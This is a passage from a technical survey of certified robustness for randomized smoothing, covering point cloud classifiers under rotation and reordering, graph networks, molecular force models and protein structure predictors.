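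A lower p gives a lower κ, which gives a lower final probability, so the result cannot exceed the true minimum if all three bounds hold. With 10,000 draws and a lower bound of 0.99 on p, the second step would use roughly the 9,865th smallest ratio instead of the 9,900th. In the third step, a true probability of 0.51 would usually be too close to one half to certify with 10,000 draws. It would have to be about 0.517, or about 0.505 with 100,000 draws.

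Only the first step uses the network, so the other two can use many draws with little computation. The table gives average times on one processor with 10,000 draws per bound, excluding the time to run the network.

| Invariance | Method | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Closed formula | Under 0.001 s |
| Rotation in the plane | Sampling four numbers | 0.05 s |
| Rotation in space | Sampling 18 numbers, with numerical integration | 6.3 s |

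In two dimensions, each confidence bound takes only 0.59 seconds to compute, even with 100,000 draws. In three dimensions, computing the certificate takes longer than running the invariant PointNet on the noisy copies of the input, although the network runs on a graphics processor.

The reported confidence level is slightly too high. The three bounds have error probabilities of α, α/2 and α/3, which add up to 11α/6. With α = 0.001, the argument supports a confidence of 99.8% rather than 99.9%. Schuchardt and Günnemann cite the Holm-Bonferroni correction, but that procedure tests several hypotheses in order of their p-values and does not justify these levels for three bounds that must all hold. Using α/3 for each bound would restore the 99.9% with almost no loss.

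The times in the table are also for only one altered input. The orbit-based certificate gives a radius and covers every measurement error within it. The tight certificate for rotation gives a yes or no for a particular X′, and another X′ requires new draws with their own chance of error. To cover all errors up to a given size, we would have to minimize the bound over every combination of parameters that such errors can produce. This seems feasible in the plane, where only three parameters matter, but Schuchardt and Günnemann do not attempt it.

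The method also extends to the version of smoothing that compares y only with the runner-up class. We then also need the largest probability that an invariant classifier can give the runner-up at X′, and the same derivation provides it with the inequality reversed. For shifts, this replaces the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) by

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₂ is the runner-up's probability on noisy copies of X. The orbit-based certificate uses the same radius, so it remains just as strong for shifts.

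### Reflections and reorderings

In 2022, Schuchardt and Günnemann had no tight certificates for reflection or reordering, though they thought their method might extend to both. None seems to have appeared by October 2026. The orbit-based certificate covers both symmetries, but the argument about flat boundaries suggests it is usually not tight for them either. Reordering the points leaves a flat boundary unchanged only if the boundary's direction is the same for every point. The worst-case boundary meets this condition only when all points move by the same amount, so a better bound must exist for any other displacement.

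Adding reflections to the rotations of the plane looks manageable. Each average would gain a second term, for the mirror image of the cloud. The worst-case classifier would compare two sums of Bessel functions, and sampling it would require eight normal random numbers instead of four.

The average over reorderings is much harder to compute because it has one term for every possible order, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms for 20 identical points. Their sum is the permanent of an N × N matrix, which is similar to the determinant but which no known algorithm can compute exactly in polynomial time. The orbit-based certificate needs only the best one-to-one matching, which gives the largest term, and the Hungarian algorithm finds it quickly. Randomized algorithms can approximate the permanent, but a certificate built on them would have to account for the approximation error.

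## How much do gray-box certificates gain over black-box ones in experiments?

The gain depends almost entirely on how the input is perturbed. If a point cloud rotates by a few degrees, the orbit-based certificate still covers nearly as many predictions as it does without the rotation, whereas ordinary randomized smoothing covers almost none. If the points only move independently, the two certificates are almost equally strong. The tight certificate for rotation is provably stronger than the orbit-based one, but Schuchardt and Günnemann found no benefit from it on realistic data.

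### Data, models and settings

The 2022 experiments used two point cloud datasets, made from ModelNet40 and MNIST. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer models of objects, 2,468 of them for testing. Schuchardt and Günnemann sampled 1,024 points from each object's surface and scaled the cloud to fit into a sphere of radius 1. They turned each bright pixel in the 10,000 MNIST test digits into a point in the plane, then dropped or repeated points until every digit had 1,024. They also merged the classes 6 and 9 because a rotation-invariant model cannot tell them apart.

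The experiments used three classifiers, all exactly invariant to rotation and shift. Two were the versions of PointNet and DGCNN that average their class scores over several PCA poses. The third was a PointNet with a self-attention layer that learns how much weight to give each pose when combining them. Each model was trained on noisy point clouds with the same σ used in its test.

Each smoothed prediction used 1,000 noisy copies of the input, and each confidence bound used 10,000. The stated confidence is 99.9%, although one line of the appendix gives α as 0.01 instead of 0.001. Abstentions by the smoothed classifier counted as errors. The black-box and gray-box certificates were applied to the same smoothed classifiers, so any difference in the guarantees comes from the certification method, not the models' behavior.

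### A small perturbation followed by a rotation

In the main test, Schuchardt and Günnemann added a random perturbation of norm 0.1 to each test cloud and then rotated it by up to 10°. They did this ten times for each cloud and angle, choosing a random axis for the ModelNet40 objects. With σ = 0.1, they counted how often the original prediction was correct and the certificate guaranteed that it would not change.

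This share fell almost to zero at 2° for ordinary randomized smoothing, but hardly changed with the angle for either gray-box certificate. The table below shows why, for an MNIST cloud of average norm (10.67). The last two columns give the lower bound on p that each certificate needs.

| Rotation | Raw distance | Black-box: p above | Orbit-based: p above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.100 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
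| 1° | 0.211 | 0.983 | 0.841 |
| 1.5° | 0.297 | 0.9985 | 0.841 |
| 2° | 0.386 | 0.99994 | 0.841 |

At 2°, the black-box method cannot certify an average cloud, however good the model is, because it would need a bound above 0.9993, the most that 10,000 noisy copies can provide. It can certify only clouds with a norm below about 8.7. The orbit-based certificate undoes the rotation first, which leaves a distance of 0.1 at every angle.

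The appendix repeats the test on MNIST and ModelNet40 with σ between 0.05 and 0.2, perturbation sizes of 0.5σ, σ and 2σ, and angles up to 90°. The pattern was the same in every setting, including for all three ModelNet40 classifiers.

The size of the gap depends on the angle chosen for the test. It is zero at 0° and as large as possible at 90°. The random choice of perturbations matters less, because alignment never increases the distance. An orbit-based certificate with a radius above 0.1 therefore covers every perturbation of norm 0.1 at every angle.

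In the main test, every sample that the tight certificate guaranteed could also be guaranteed without it. This certificate has to be calculated separately for each altered input, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit for some specially chosen perturbation.

### Where the tight certificate is much stronger

Schuchardt and Günnemann also compared the formulas in two dimensions, without a neural network. In one comparison, the altered input was a larger copy of the original. Enlarging a cloud involves no rotation, so the orbit-based certificate for rotation has the same radius as the black-box one. For a cloud of norm 0.01, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, that radius is about 0.4, while the tight certificate holds up to 0.73.

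This cloud is so small compared with the noise that it behaves like the single point at the centre of rotation in the previous section, whose worst-case boundary is a circle. A circle that contains 80% of the noise has a radius of 0.90, and the centre of the noise must move by 0.73 before the share inside the circle falls to one half.

No useful classifier works under these conditions. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the points lie about 0.0003 from the origin, and the noise moves each by about 0.7, which erases any shape they formed. A perturbation of 0.73 would make the cloud 74 times as large.

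The tight certificate depends on the ratio of the cloud's norm to σ, and in this example that ratio is 0.02. The smoothed models stay above 50% accuracy only for σ up to about 0.25. Even at that σ, the ratio for a cloud of average norm is 43 for MNIST and 77 for ModelNet40.

Schuchardt and Günnemann varied the perturbation's direction over a 100 × 100 grid, for clouds with norms from σ/100 to 10σ. For the smallest clouds, the tight certificate beat the black-box one in every direction, as long as the perturbation was no larger than σ. As the clouds grew, this advantage narrowed until it held only for perturbations that closely resemble a rotation, which the orbit-based certificate already covers.

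For an average MNIST cloud with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the orbit-based radius is 0.58. If an attacker enlarges the cloud, the exact tight bound increases this by only about 0.00007. But the tight certificate requires two more confidence bounds, which reduce the radius by about 0.04 with 10,000 draws each. This explains why its valid lower bound sometimes certified fewer predictions than the orbit-based method when Schuchardt and Günnemann enlarged MNIST digits. The loss was largest at σ = 0.1, the smallest σ in that test.

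### How much of a perturbation alignment removes

A cloud of 1,024 points in three-dimensional space has 3,072 coordinates, but a rigid motion has only six degrees of freedom, three for the shift and three for the rotation. If every coordinate has an independent random error of the same typical size, each direction in the 3,072-dimensional space accounts for an equal share of the squared norm on average. Aligning the perturbed cloud with the original then removes 6/3,072 of the squared norm, or about 0.2%, which reduces a perturbation's norm from 0.1 to 0.0999.

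The share is larger for smaller clouds. The table applies when the errors are small compared with the cloud and the points do not all lie on one line.

| Points | Coordinates | Share of the squared norm removed | Additional error covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 67% | 73% |
| 20 | 60 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 300 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

An attacker can choose a perturbation with no rigid part, so that alignment removes nothing. A plot of certified accuracy against the largest permitted raw distance would therefore look the same for the black-box and orbit-based certificates. Schuchardt and Günnemann point out that shift invariance makes the volume of the certified region infinitely larger, but all the additional volume lies in the directions of the shifts, so it would not change the plot.

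When Schuchardt and Günnemann enlarged MNIST digits with σ = 0.2, the certificates for rotation alone reached a perturbation norm of about 0.62, but those for rotation and shift still covered some predictions at 0.8. For a cloud of average norm, these correspond to enlargements of 5.8% and 7.5%. At least some of the digits must have been off-centre, because enlarging a cloud about the origin shifts it only if it is off-centre, and shift invariance removed this shift from the perturbation.

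### Reordering the points

Unlike rotation, reordering cannot happen gradually. As long as every point moves by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, the best matching assigns each point to its own original position, so alignment doesn't reduce the distance. The gain comes when the order of the rows changes. For example, swapping two points that are 0.6 apart creates a raw distance of 0.85 without changing the object.

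In 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues certified PointNet and DGCNN on ModelNet40 for the correspondence distance, which is the distance after the best reordering of the points. They repeated each experiment five times. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.05, PointNet was 88% accurate and DGCNN 90.4%, and their certified accuracies were almost the same at most distances. With σ = 0.25, accuracy fell to 75.5% for PointNet and 79.9% for DGCNN, and DGCNN's certified accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher. The largest certified distance grew in proportion to σ and reached about 0.8.

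These are the ordinary randomized smoothing radii, and the proof of invariance changes only the distance they refer to. The experiment therefore has no separate gray-box curve. Its main practical result is that smoothing gives the same kind of guarantee for both networks, although the white-box method 3DVerifier cannot handle DGCNN.

### Adding gradients

Before anyone used invariance, researchers had strengthened randomized smoothing with the gradient of p, the rate at which the top class's probability changes as the input moves. For a given p, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary and the steepest possible gradient, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, this is 0.27 per unit of distance. If the real model has a smaller gradient, it cannot be that classifier, so the certified radius can grow.

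The certified radius grows most when the gradient is zero. The worst-case classifier then returns the top class between two parallel boundaries equally far from the input. This raises the radius from 0.233 to 0.258 for p = 0.99, and from 0.084 to 0.127 for p = 0.8. Real gradients are usually not zero, so the gain is smaller. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the best possible bounds from p and the gradient and finds only modest improvements for classifiers. It calls this a "meaningful negative result", because no other formula could certify a larger radius from the same information.

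Measuring the gradient also takes many noisy samples, and the number grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) estimates that the full gradient would take 10 billion samples for an image from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and almost a trillion for one from ImageNet. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, as many as the coordinates of a 1,024-point cloud. The paper avoids taking this many samples by using only norms of the gradient, which are enough for its certificates.

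If rotating or shifting a point cloud never changes p, the gradient of p must be zero in the six directions of rigid motion. Invariance leaves the other 3,066 components unknown, which also explains why it helps so little against unstructured noise.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gets its additional information by running the model under a second noise distribution. The earlier methods it reviews use at most second-order information, because higher orders are hard to use.

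Gradients have helped more in regression, where the output is a number. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* smooths a model by averaging its outputs under Gaussian noise, and certifies that this average changes by at most ε. The simplest certificate uses only C, an upper bound on the variance of the noisy outputs, and has the radius

R = σ√(log(1 + ε²/C)).

If we also know G, the norm of the gradient of the averaged output, a perturbation of length R can change the average by at most

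√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG.

The certified radius is the largest R for which this is no more than ε. Suppose a model predicts an angle, its noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, σ is 0.5 and the tolerance ε is 10°. The variance alone gives a radius of 0.376. Knowing the gradient norm as well would raise the radius to 0.506 if the norm were zero, but only to 0.381 if it were 0.3.

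The paper tested a version that also uses the output's mean and known range. On 100 images for each of two tasks, it compared this version with α-smoothing, an earlier method that discards extreme outputs before averaging.

| Average certified radius | Angle of a digit, within 10° | Age of a face, within 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Without the gradient | 0.090 | 1.651 |
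| With the gradient | 0.210 | 2.152 |

On the digits, the gradient more than doubled the radius, partly because it made much stronger noise usable (the best σ was 0.75 with the gradient and 0.06 without it). On the faces, the gradient increased the radius by 30%, and most of the advantage over α-smoothing came from the other statistics.

The ratio of 1.76 between 0.210 and 0.120 compares two different guarantees. α-smoothing guarantees that the output stays close to the base model's prediction, whereas the new certificate refers to the smoothed model's own prediction. Both methods use a setting of 0.9, but it is a statistical confidence for the new method and a target share of acceptable outputs for α-smoothing. The new method's confidence intervals are also only approximately valid for finite samples. In a check with σ = 0.5, an attack succeeded within the certified radius for two of the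 100 digits, which should not happen if a certificate is correct. The paper attributes this to sampling error.

The digit experiment also provides no evidence about invariance. Its network is rotation-equivariant, but any other network with the same statistics would get the same certificate.

### Adding the structure of a graph network

Gradients have to be estimated, but a graph neural network's design determines the paths along which information can travel through it. Each node repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours, so after two rounds the prediction for a node can depend only on nodes at most two edges away. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) used this in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* to certify predictions against an attacker who can change all the features of several nodes.

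Their noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides all of a node's features with probability p_a. If no information from the attacked nodes reaches the target node, the attack cannot change the target node's prediction. Let q be the probability that some information gets through. In the worst case, the attacker lowers the top class's probability by q and raises the runner-up's by q. The prediction is therefore safe if the gap between the two probabilities is greater than 2q.

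For a single attacked node connected to the target by one path of ℓ edges,

q = (1 − p_d)^ℓ (1 − p_a).

In one experiment, Scholten and colleagues used p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, which gives q = 0.142 for a direct neighbour and 0.098 for a node two edges away. If the attacker controls several nodes, the chance that all their messages fail is at least the product of each message's chance of failing. With a large enough gap, the method can certify robustness to an attacker who controls up to four direct neighbours or six nodes two edges away, if each has only one path to the target. A black-box certificate cannot distinguish these cases because it does not account for where in the graph the attack takes place.

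On Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by 7,981 citations, the gray-box method used 2,000 noisy samples and took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds of preparation. An earlier black-box certificate used a million samples and took up to 25 minutes. The black-box guarantee covers only a limited number of changed attributes across the whole graph, so it becomes very weak when an attacker can rewrite nodes with many attributes.

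Removing edges before classification strengthens the gray-box certificate further, since it leaves fewer paths for an attack. Reducing the number of edge entries from 15,962 to 14,606 significantly increased the certified share of predictions, while accuracy stayed at 80%. The stronger certificate assumes that the attacker acts only after the edges are removed and cannot influence which ones the method removes.

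The certificate also requires the graph's structure to be known, and an attacker who could add edges might create any number of new paths. Even if the model gives the same answer on every noisy copy, the method can certify only a limited number of attacked nodes. If the noise only hides features, with p_a = 0.85, the chance that all attacked nodes are hidden is 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52 for four nodes and 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44 for five. Since q must stay below one half, this chance must be above one half, so the method can never certify five nodes with this noise. More samples cannot raise this limit, and Scholten and colleagues suggest that this is why a few thousand are enough.

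## What can be guaranteed for molecules and proteins?

Models in chemistry and biology may take atom positions, a graph of bonds or a protein sequence as input, and what a small change means depends on the input. A small change to positions is a measurement error or an error left over from an earlier simulation step. In a graph it is an added or missing bond, and in a sequence it is a mutation. Researchers have certified models that use positions or graphs, though the certified changes to positions are tiny. There seems to be no published certificate, as of October 2026, for models that predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

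### Why forces have to turn

A simulation of a molecule's motion needs the force on every atom at every step. These forces are the downhill slopes of the molecule's energy. Rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged but rotates the forces with it. Shifting the molecule leaves the forces unchanged.

For example, a carbon–carbon bond behaves roughly like a spring with a stiffness of 620 kcal/mol/Å² (kilocalories per mole per square ångström). If we stretch it by 0.01 Å, it pulls each of its atoms inwards along the bond with a force of 6.2 kcal/mol/Å. If we then rotate the molecule by 90° about an axis perpendicular to the bond, the forces must rotate with it. The old and new forces on each atom differ by 8.8 kcal/mol/Å, although each is correct for its orientation. A model that predicted the old forces for the rotated molecule would be wrong, because those forces would now be perpendicular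 to the bond.

In their 2023 definition, Schuchardt and colleagues therefore turn the new forces back before comparing them with the old ones, so the difference in this example is zero. For an equivariant model, a certificate for small displacements is then enough, as shown earlier. With randomized smoothing, however, the smoothed model must be equivariant, not just the base model.

### Conditions on the noise and the combining rule

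Schuchardt and colleagues prove that a smoothed model is equivariant under three conditions:

1. The base model is equivariant.
2. Noisy copies of a rotated molecule have the same distribution as rotated noisy copies of the original.
3. Turning all the outputs for the noisy copies also turns the single prediction that the smoothed model makes from them.

Gaussian noise of equal strength on every coordinate meets the second condition. A majority vote over class labels meets the third, because rotating a molecule does not change what the labels mean. Some common ways of combining vectors don't meet the third condition.

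One such rule takes the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose a model predicts the force on an atom in the plane, and its noisy outputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal probability. The median is 0 in both coordinates, so the smoothed force is zero. If the molecule turns by 45°, the outputs become (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The median of the second coordinate is now 0.71, so the smoothed force is no longer zero.

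Averaging the outputs meets the condition, because the average of rotated vectors is the rotated average. However, the certificate for averaging requires known limits on the outputs, since one huge value can move an average arbitrarily far. Forces have no natural upper limit, because the repulsion between two atoms keeps growing as they get closer.

### Center smoothing

Center smoothing needs no such limits. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) developed it for outputs such as images and sets. The method predicts the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. The ball is in the output space, so for forces its radius is in kcal/mol/Å. Moving an output that is already far outside the ball does not change the prediction. The method is equivariant under every transformation that preserves distances between outputs, because the smallest ball moves with the outputs.

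The guarantee follows from an overlap between two balls. Suppose that, for every input x′ within a distance ε of x, a ball of radius R around the prediction f(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs for x′. The prediction f(x′) is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of those outputs, so the two balls share at least one output. The smallest ball has a radius of at most R, because the ball around f(x) already contains enough outputs. The predictions f(x) and f(x′) are therefore at most 2R apart.

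To find R, Kumar and Goldstein use the worst-case bound from ordinary smoothing and treat "inside the ball" as a class. If the ball is to keep a share of at least ½ + Δ after a displacement of ε, it must contain a share of at least

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ)

of the noisy outputs for x itself. The margin Δ allows for sampling errors. Finding the exact smallest ball can take too much computation, so they choose the noisy output with the smallest median distance to all the others. This raises the bound from 2R to 3R.

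For Δ = 0.05 and 10,000 samples, the following table gives the required share, including a correction for sampling error.

| Displacement ε | Share of outputs the ball must contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% |
| σ | 88.6% |
| 2σ | 99.95% |

Just above 2σ, the required share exceeds 100%, so the method gives no bound. A hundred times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 2.8σ. The bound stays above zero even when ε is zero, as long as the model's outputs vary under the noise.

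### Forces in eight molecules

Schuchardt and colleagues applied center smoothing to MD17, a collection of eight datasets, each with 133,770 to 993,237 configurations of one molecule. For each molecule, they trained DimeNet++, an equivariant network, on 1,000 configurations and certified its predictions on 1,000 others. They repeated this with five random seeds. DimeNet++ predicts energies and computes the forces from their derivatives.

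The noise had a standard deviation of σ = 1 femtometre (fm). Each certificate used 30,000 noisy copies and holds with 99% probability, and the smoothed model never abstained. The guarantees cover displacements of up to 2 fm, measured after the best reordering, rotation and shift. The table gives the ranges over the eight molecules in kcal/mol/Å and includes two other networks.

| Network | Average test error | Average certified change in the forces |
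|---|---|---|
| DimeNet++ | 0.19 to 0.74 | 2 to 13 times smaller than the test error |
| SchNet | 0.51 to 1.89 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| SphereNet | 0.45 to 1.4 | 0.35 to 1.61 |

SphereNet is more accurate than SchNet, but its guarantees are about ten times weaker. This may be because SphereNet, unlike SchNet, uses torsion angles, which can change quickly when atoms lie almost in a line, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

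### The scale of the guarantee

One femtometre (fm) is 0.00001 Å. The PDB format, a standard for storing molecular structures, records coordinates to a thousandth of an ångström, so rounding can move each coordinate by up to 50 fm. Saving and reloading a molecule in this format can therefore move it outside the certified region.

Thermal motion is larger still. In equilibrium, the stiffness of a vibration times its mean squared amplitude equals the temperature times Boltzmann's constant. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) uses this relation to test models that predict energies and forces. For the carbon–carbon spring at room temperature, the relation gives a typical change in bond length of about 0.03 Å, or 3,000 fm, which is 1,500 times the largest certified displacement. Even the artificial noise that *Proof-Carrying Materials*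 (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) adds to atom positions in one test has a standard deviation of 1,000 fm.

A larger radius would not necessarily make the guarantee more useful, because the true forces also change when atoms move. Stretching the spring by 2 fm changes its force by 0.012 kcal/mol/Å, far below the test errors. Stretching it by 0.03 Å changes the force by about 19 kcal/mol/Å, and an accurate model has to reproduce that change. At thermal scale, a useful certificate would have to limit the error in the predicted forces rather than how much they change.

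Schuchardt and colleagues also tried σ = 10 fm and σ = 100 fm. The largest certified displacement and the certified bound on the change in forces both grew roughly in proportion to σ. For DimeNet++ with σ = 100 fm, this scaling implies a bound of roughly 8 to 50 times the original test errors, for displacements of up to only 0.002 Å.

The guarantees also apply only to single predictions, not to whole simulations. Certifying one configuration took about 38 seconds on one graphics processor, so certifying every step of a million-step simulation would take over a year. Even with every step certified, a permitted change in the forces at one step would displace the atoms at the next, and these displacements could accumulate beyond the certified radius.

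Center smoothing can also break energy conservation. DimeNet++ derives its forces from an energy, so moving the atoms around a closed path does no net work. The centre of a ball of noisy forces need not be the slope of any energy, so a long simulation could gradually heat up or cool down. Averaging the forces would avoid this, because the average of the slopes is the slope of the average energy.

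### Molecular graphs

For graphs, the smoothing noise deletes existing edges with one probability and adds missing ones with another. These probabilities do not depend on how the atoms are numbered, so the noise preserves the symmetry under renumbering. If the base model's output does not depend on the numbering either, the certificate holds for the graph edit distance.

In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) tested this noise on MUTAG, a set of 188 compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They deleted each edge with probability 0.4 and added each missing edge with probability 0.2. They report certifying a large share of the compounds against both added and deleted edges, and knew of no earlier certificate for classifying whole graphs.

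This noise destroys most of a molecule's structure. In a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, 133 pairs of atoms have no bond. On average, the noise leaves 12 of the real bonds and adds about 27 false ones. A classifier can still do well despite this noise if the label depends mainly on which elements the molecule contains, because the noise doesn't change the atoms' elements. We could then infer little from the certificate about a classifier that needs the exact pattern of bonds.

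Schuchardt and colleagues extended several deterministic certificates to edits with unequal costs. Varying these costs shows which kind of edit threatens a model more. On networks of scientific papers, raising the cost of additions usually increased certified accuracy much more than raising the cost of deletions.

Deletions mattered more than additions on MUTAG and on PROTEINS, a set of 1,113 protein graphs. For one budget on PROTEINS, certified accuracy was 61.2% when each deletion used four units of the budget and each addition used one, and 55.6% when these weights were swapped. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the graphs are denser and that the network takes a maximum over all nodes. The certificate applies only to a simple network with one graph-convolution layer. Training and certifying a model took 1.2 hours on MUTAG and 48.1 hours on PROTEINS.

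Jin, Yu and Zhang (2022) instead measure changes with a Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the relations between nodes in two graphs. According to Schuchardt and colleagues, this is among the methods that match each node partly to several others, which is unnecessary when renumbering the nodes leaves the model's output exactly the same.

These certificates are most useful against errors in the data describing a molecule, because breaking a real bond creates a different substance, which may well need a different label.

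### Protein sequences and structures

The PROTEINS certificates do not cover mutations. Each node in these graphs represents a piece of a folded protein, such as a helix, and an edge joins two pieces that are neighbours in the sequence or in space. A mutation replaces, inserts or deletes amino acids in the sequence, which can change many edges at once.

A sequence has no orientation, so rotation invariance cannot enlarge a certified region of sequences. Rotation matters only for the output of a structure predictor, because the same structure can appear in any pose. Researchers therefore align two predicted structures before computing the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between them.

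Attacks on structure predictors show why a certificate would be useful. Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, made small changes to protein sequences and compared the structures RoseTTAFold predicted before and after. They limited the changes with BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins. The RMSD between the two predictions ranged from 0.119 Å, almost no change, to 34.162 Å, a completely different structure. Predictions that changed more under attack tended to be farther from the true structure, with a correlation of 0.917.

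*On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) reports similarly large changes in AlphaFold's predictions for 111 proteins related to COVID-19, after replacing at most five amino acids in sequences of hundreds or thousands. The paper also proves that finding the smallest successful change is NP-complete, so an attack may fail only because the search was too short.

These attacks assume that biologically small changes to a sequence rarely change the structure much, but some mutations do. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions by AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 with measured structures of mutated proteins. Both models have limited accuracy, particularly for the single mutations that deform a protein most. A certificate that the predicted structure stays constant would be wrong for such mutations.

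Suitable methods for sequences already exist. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify sequence classifiers by deleting random symbols and voting over the shortened sequences. Suppose we delete each amino acid with a probability of 0.9, and r of them have changed. With a probability of 0.9^r, all the changed positions disappear and the classifier receives the same input as before. If the top class has a probability of p, the prediction is safe as long as

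p − (1 − 0.9^r) > ½.

For p = 0.99, this simple bound certifies up to six substitutions. But the classifier would have to recognise a protein of 300 amino acids from about 30 of them, given in order but without their positions. Huang and colleagues also allow a different voting threshold for each class. A toxin-screening program could therefore require more votes before classifying a sequence as harmless.

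For structure predictors, center smoothing could in principle use random mutations as noise and the aligned RMSD as the distance between outputs. The RMSD satisfies the triangle inequality, which the proof requires, but the formula for Gaussian noise would have to be replaced with one for discrete noise. Computation would also be slow, because at one minute per prediction, running the predictor on 30,000 noisy sequences would take about three weeks for a single protein.

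The closest published guarantee for protein structures is for a watermark. In *MARCO*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) slightly change the positions and orientations of amino acids while a model generates a protein, so that a decoder can later identify the structure's origin. They present a smoothing certificate for the decoder, which covers whether the watermark survives changes to the structure up to a given RMSD, but not whether the protein folds as predicted or is safe.

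### Measured scores and conditional proofs

The word "certification" has other meanings in recent work on interatomic potentials, the models that predict energies and forces for simulations. Hänseroth and Dreßler use it for measurements against physical laws. A true energy does not change when a molecule rotates, for example, so they rotate small clusters of atoms at random and measure how much a potential's energies and forces deviate from the exact rule. They ran 14 such tests on 64 pretrained potentials. Each test converts the deviation d into a score

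S = exp(−d/λ),

where λ sets how strict the test is. A perfect potential scores 1.

The tests can reveal problems that a low average error hides. Hänseroth and Dreßler describe one fine-tuned potential whose errors on reference data fell while its energy surface deteriorated until simulations failed. However, a good score covers only the structures and rotations tested, and the deviation could be larger elsewhere. A robustness certificate applies to every input in its region.

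Basu and Chakraborty instead try to establish which materials a potential is reliable for. They search for materials on which it fails and use the failures to set limits on properties such as the heaviest element. They then write the result as proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs depend on stated assumptions, such as an error of 0.1 eV per atom in the reference calculations. Lean can check that the conclusions follow from these assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

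In one comparison, the limits for a potential called CHGNet admitted 97 materials. The potential did not fail on 7.2% of these, compared with 6.8% of all the materials in the benchmark, so the selection was not much better than chance despite the machine-checked proof.

Basu and Chakraborty also moved atoms slightly and measured how much CHGNet's predictions varied. This variation had almost no correlation with failure on a material (r = 0.039). A potential can therefore give stable predictions under small displacements and still be wrong about a whole family of materials.

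Adversarial attacks can improve potentials, but they don't provide any guarantees. In *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) use disagreement among several models to find structures with a chosen force error, such as 100 meV/Å (2.3 kcal/mol/Å), and add them to the training data. Starting from one structure of liquid water, they needed about 80 training structures before simulations with all their models of one type stayed stable for two nanoseconds.

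### Potentials without built-in symmetry

An orbit-based guarantee for a potential requires exact equivariance, which many current potentials lack. The table shows how the models studied by Hänseroth and Dreßler scored on rotation.

| Potentials | Treatment of rotation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, GRACE, NEP, NequIP, Allegro, SevenNet | Built in | Above 0.98 |
| MatterSim | Built from invariant descriptors | 0.82 to 0.90 |
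| EquiformerV2 | Designed to be equivariant | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| PET, ORB, AllScAIP | Learned from data | About 0 |

Deviations of very different sizes can all give a score near zero. In these symmetry tests λ is 0.001, so any deviation above about 0.008 gives a score that rounds to 0.00. EquiformerV2's scores correspond to deviations of only 0.003 to 0.004, but they show that a model designed to be equivariant may not be exactly equivariant once implemented. Rounding during calculation also adds to the deviation, especially in models that use 32-bit numbers.

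Developers accept such deviations partly for speed, because some of these models predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, which makes each simulation step faster. Hänseroth and Dreßler do not recommend excluding such models, and suggest training on more rotated structures to reduce the deviation.

AlphaFold 3 also generates atom coordinates with a network that has no built-in rotational equivariance and is trained on randomly rotated structures. The lack of equivariance would not prevent a guarantee about mutations, because the model's main input is a sequence and the aligned RMSD does not depend on the output's position or orientation. It would matter for a model that takes a protein's structure as input, for example to predict whether a drug binds to it.

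If a force model is only approximately symmetric under rotation, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. Suppose small displacements change the smoothed forces by at most δ, and rotating any of the displaced molecules changes the forces by at most e once we rotate them back. By the triangle inequality, a displacement followed by a rotation then changes the forces by at most δ + e, again after rotating them back. As with approximately invariant classifiers, e must be a proven bound, which testing random rotations cannot provide.

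We could avoid the need for e by applying a uniformly random rotation to each noisy copy before running the network. For a classifier, the probability of each class is then an average over all orientations, so it is exactly the same for every rotated copy of the input. The radius formula still holds because its worst-case argument also covers base classifiers with random outputs. For forces, we would undo the rotation on each prediction before looking for the centre. This requires no extra network runs, but a model whose answers depend strongly on orientation would get a smaller certified radius or a larger δ. There seem to be no published tests of this approach on interatomic potentials.

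## What can be guaranteed when the recording itself breaks the symmetry, as in LiDAR and medical images?

Rotating a molecule's coordinates gives exactly the data that describe the rotated molecule, but sensor recordings preserve an object's symmetry only approximately. If a car turns, a laser scanner hits different spots on its surface, and if a tissue slide turns by 30°, the camera's pixels fall on different parts of the tissue. Orbit-based certificates still cover changes that act exactly on the data, such as reordering points or turning a square image by 90°. For other changes, researchers have certified robustness to a limited number of altered points, a limited range of angles, or small changes in pixel values.

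### A turned car is not a rotated scan

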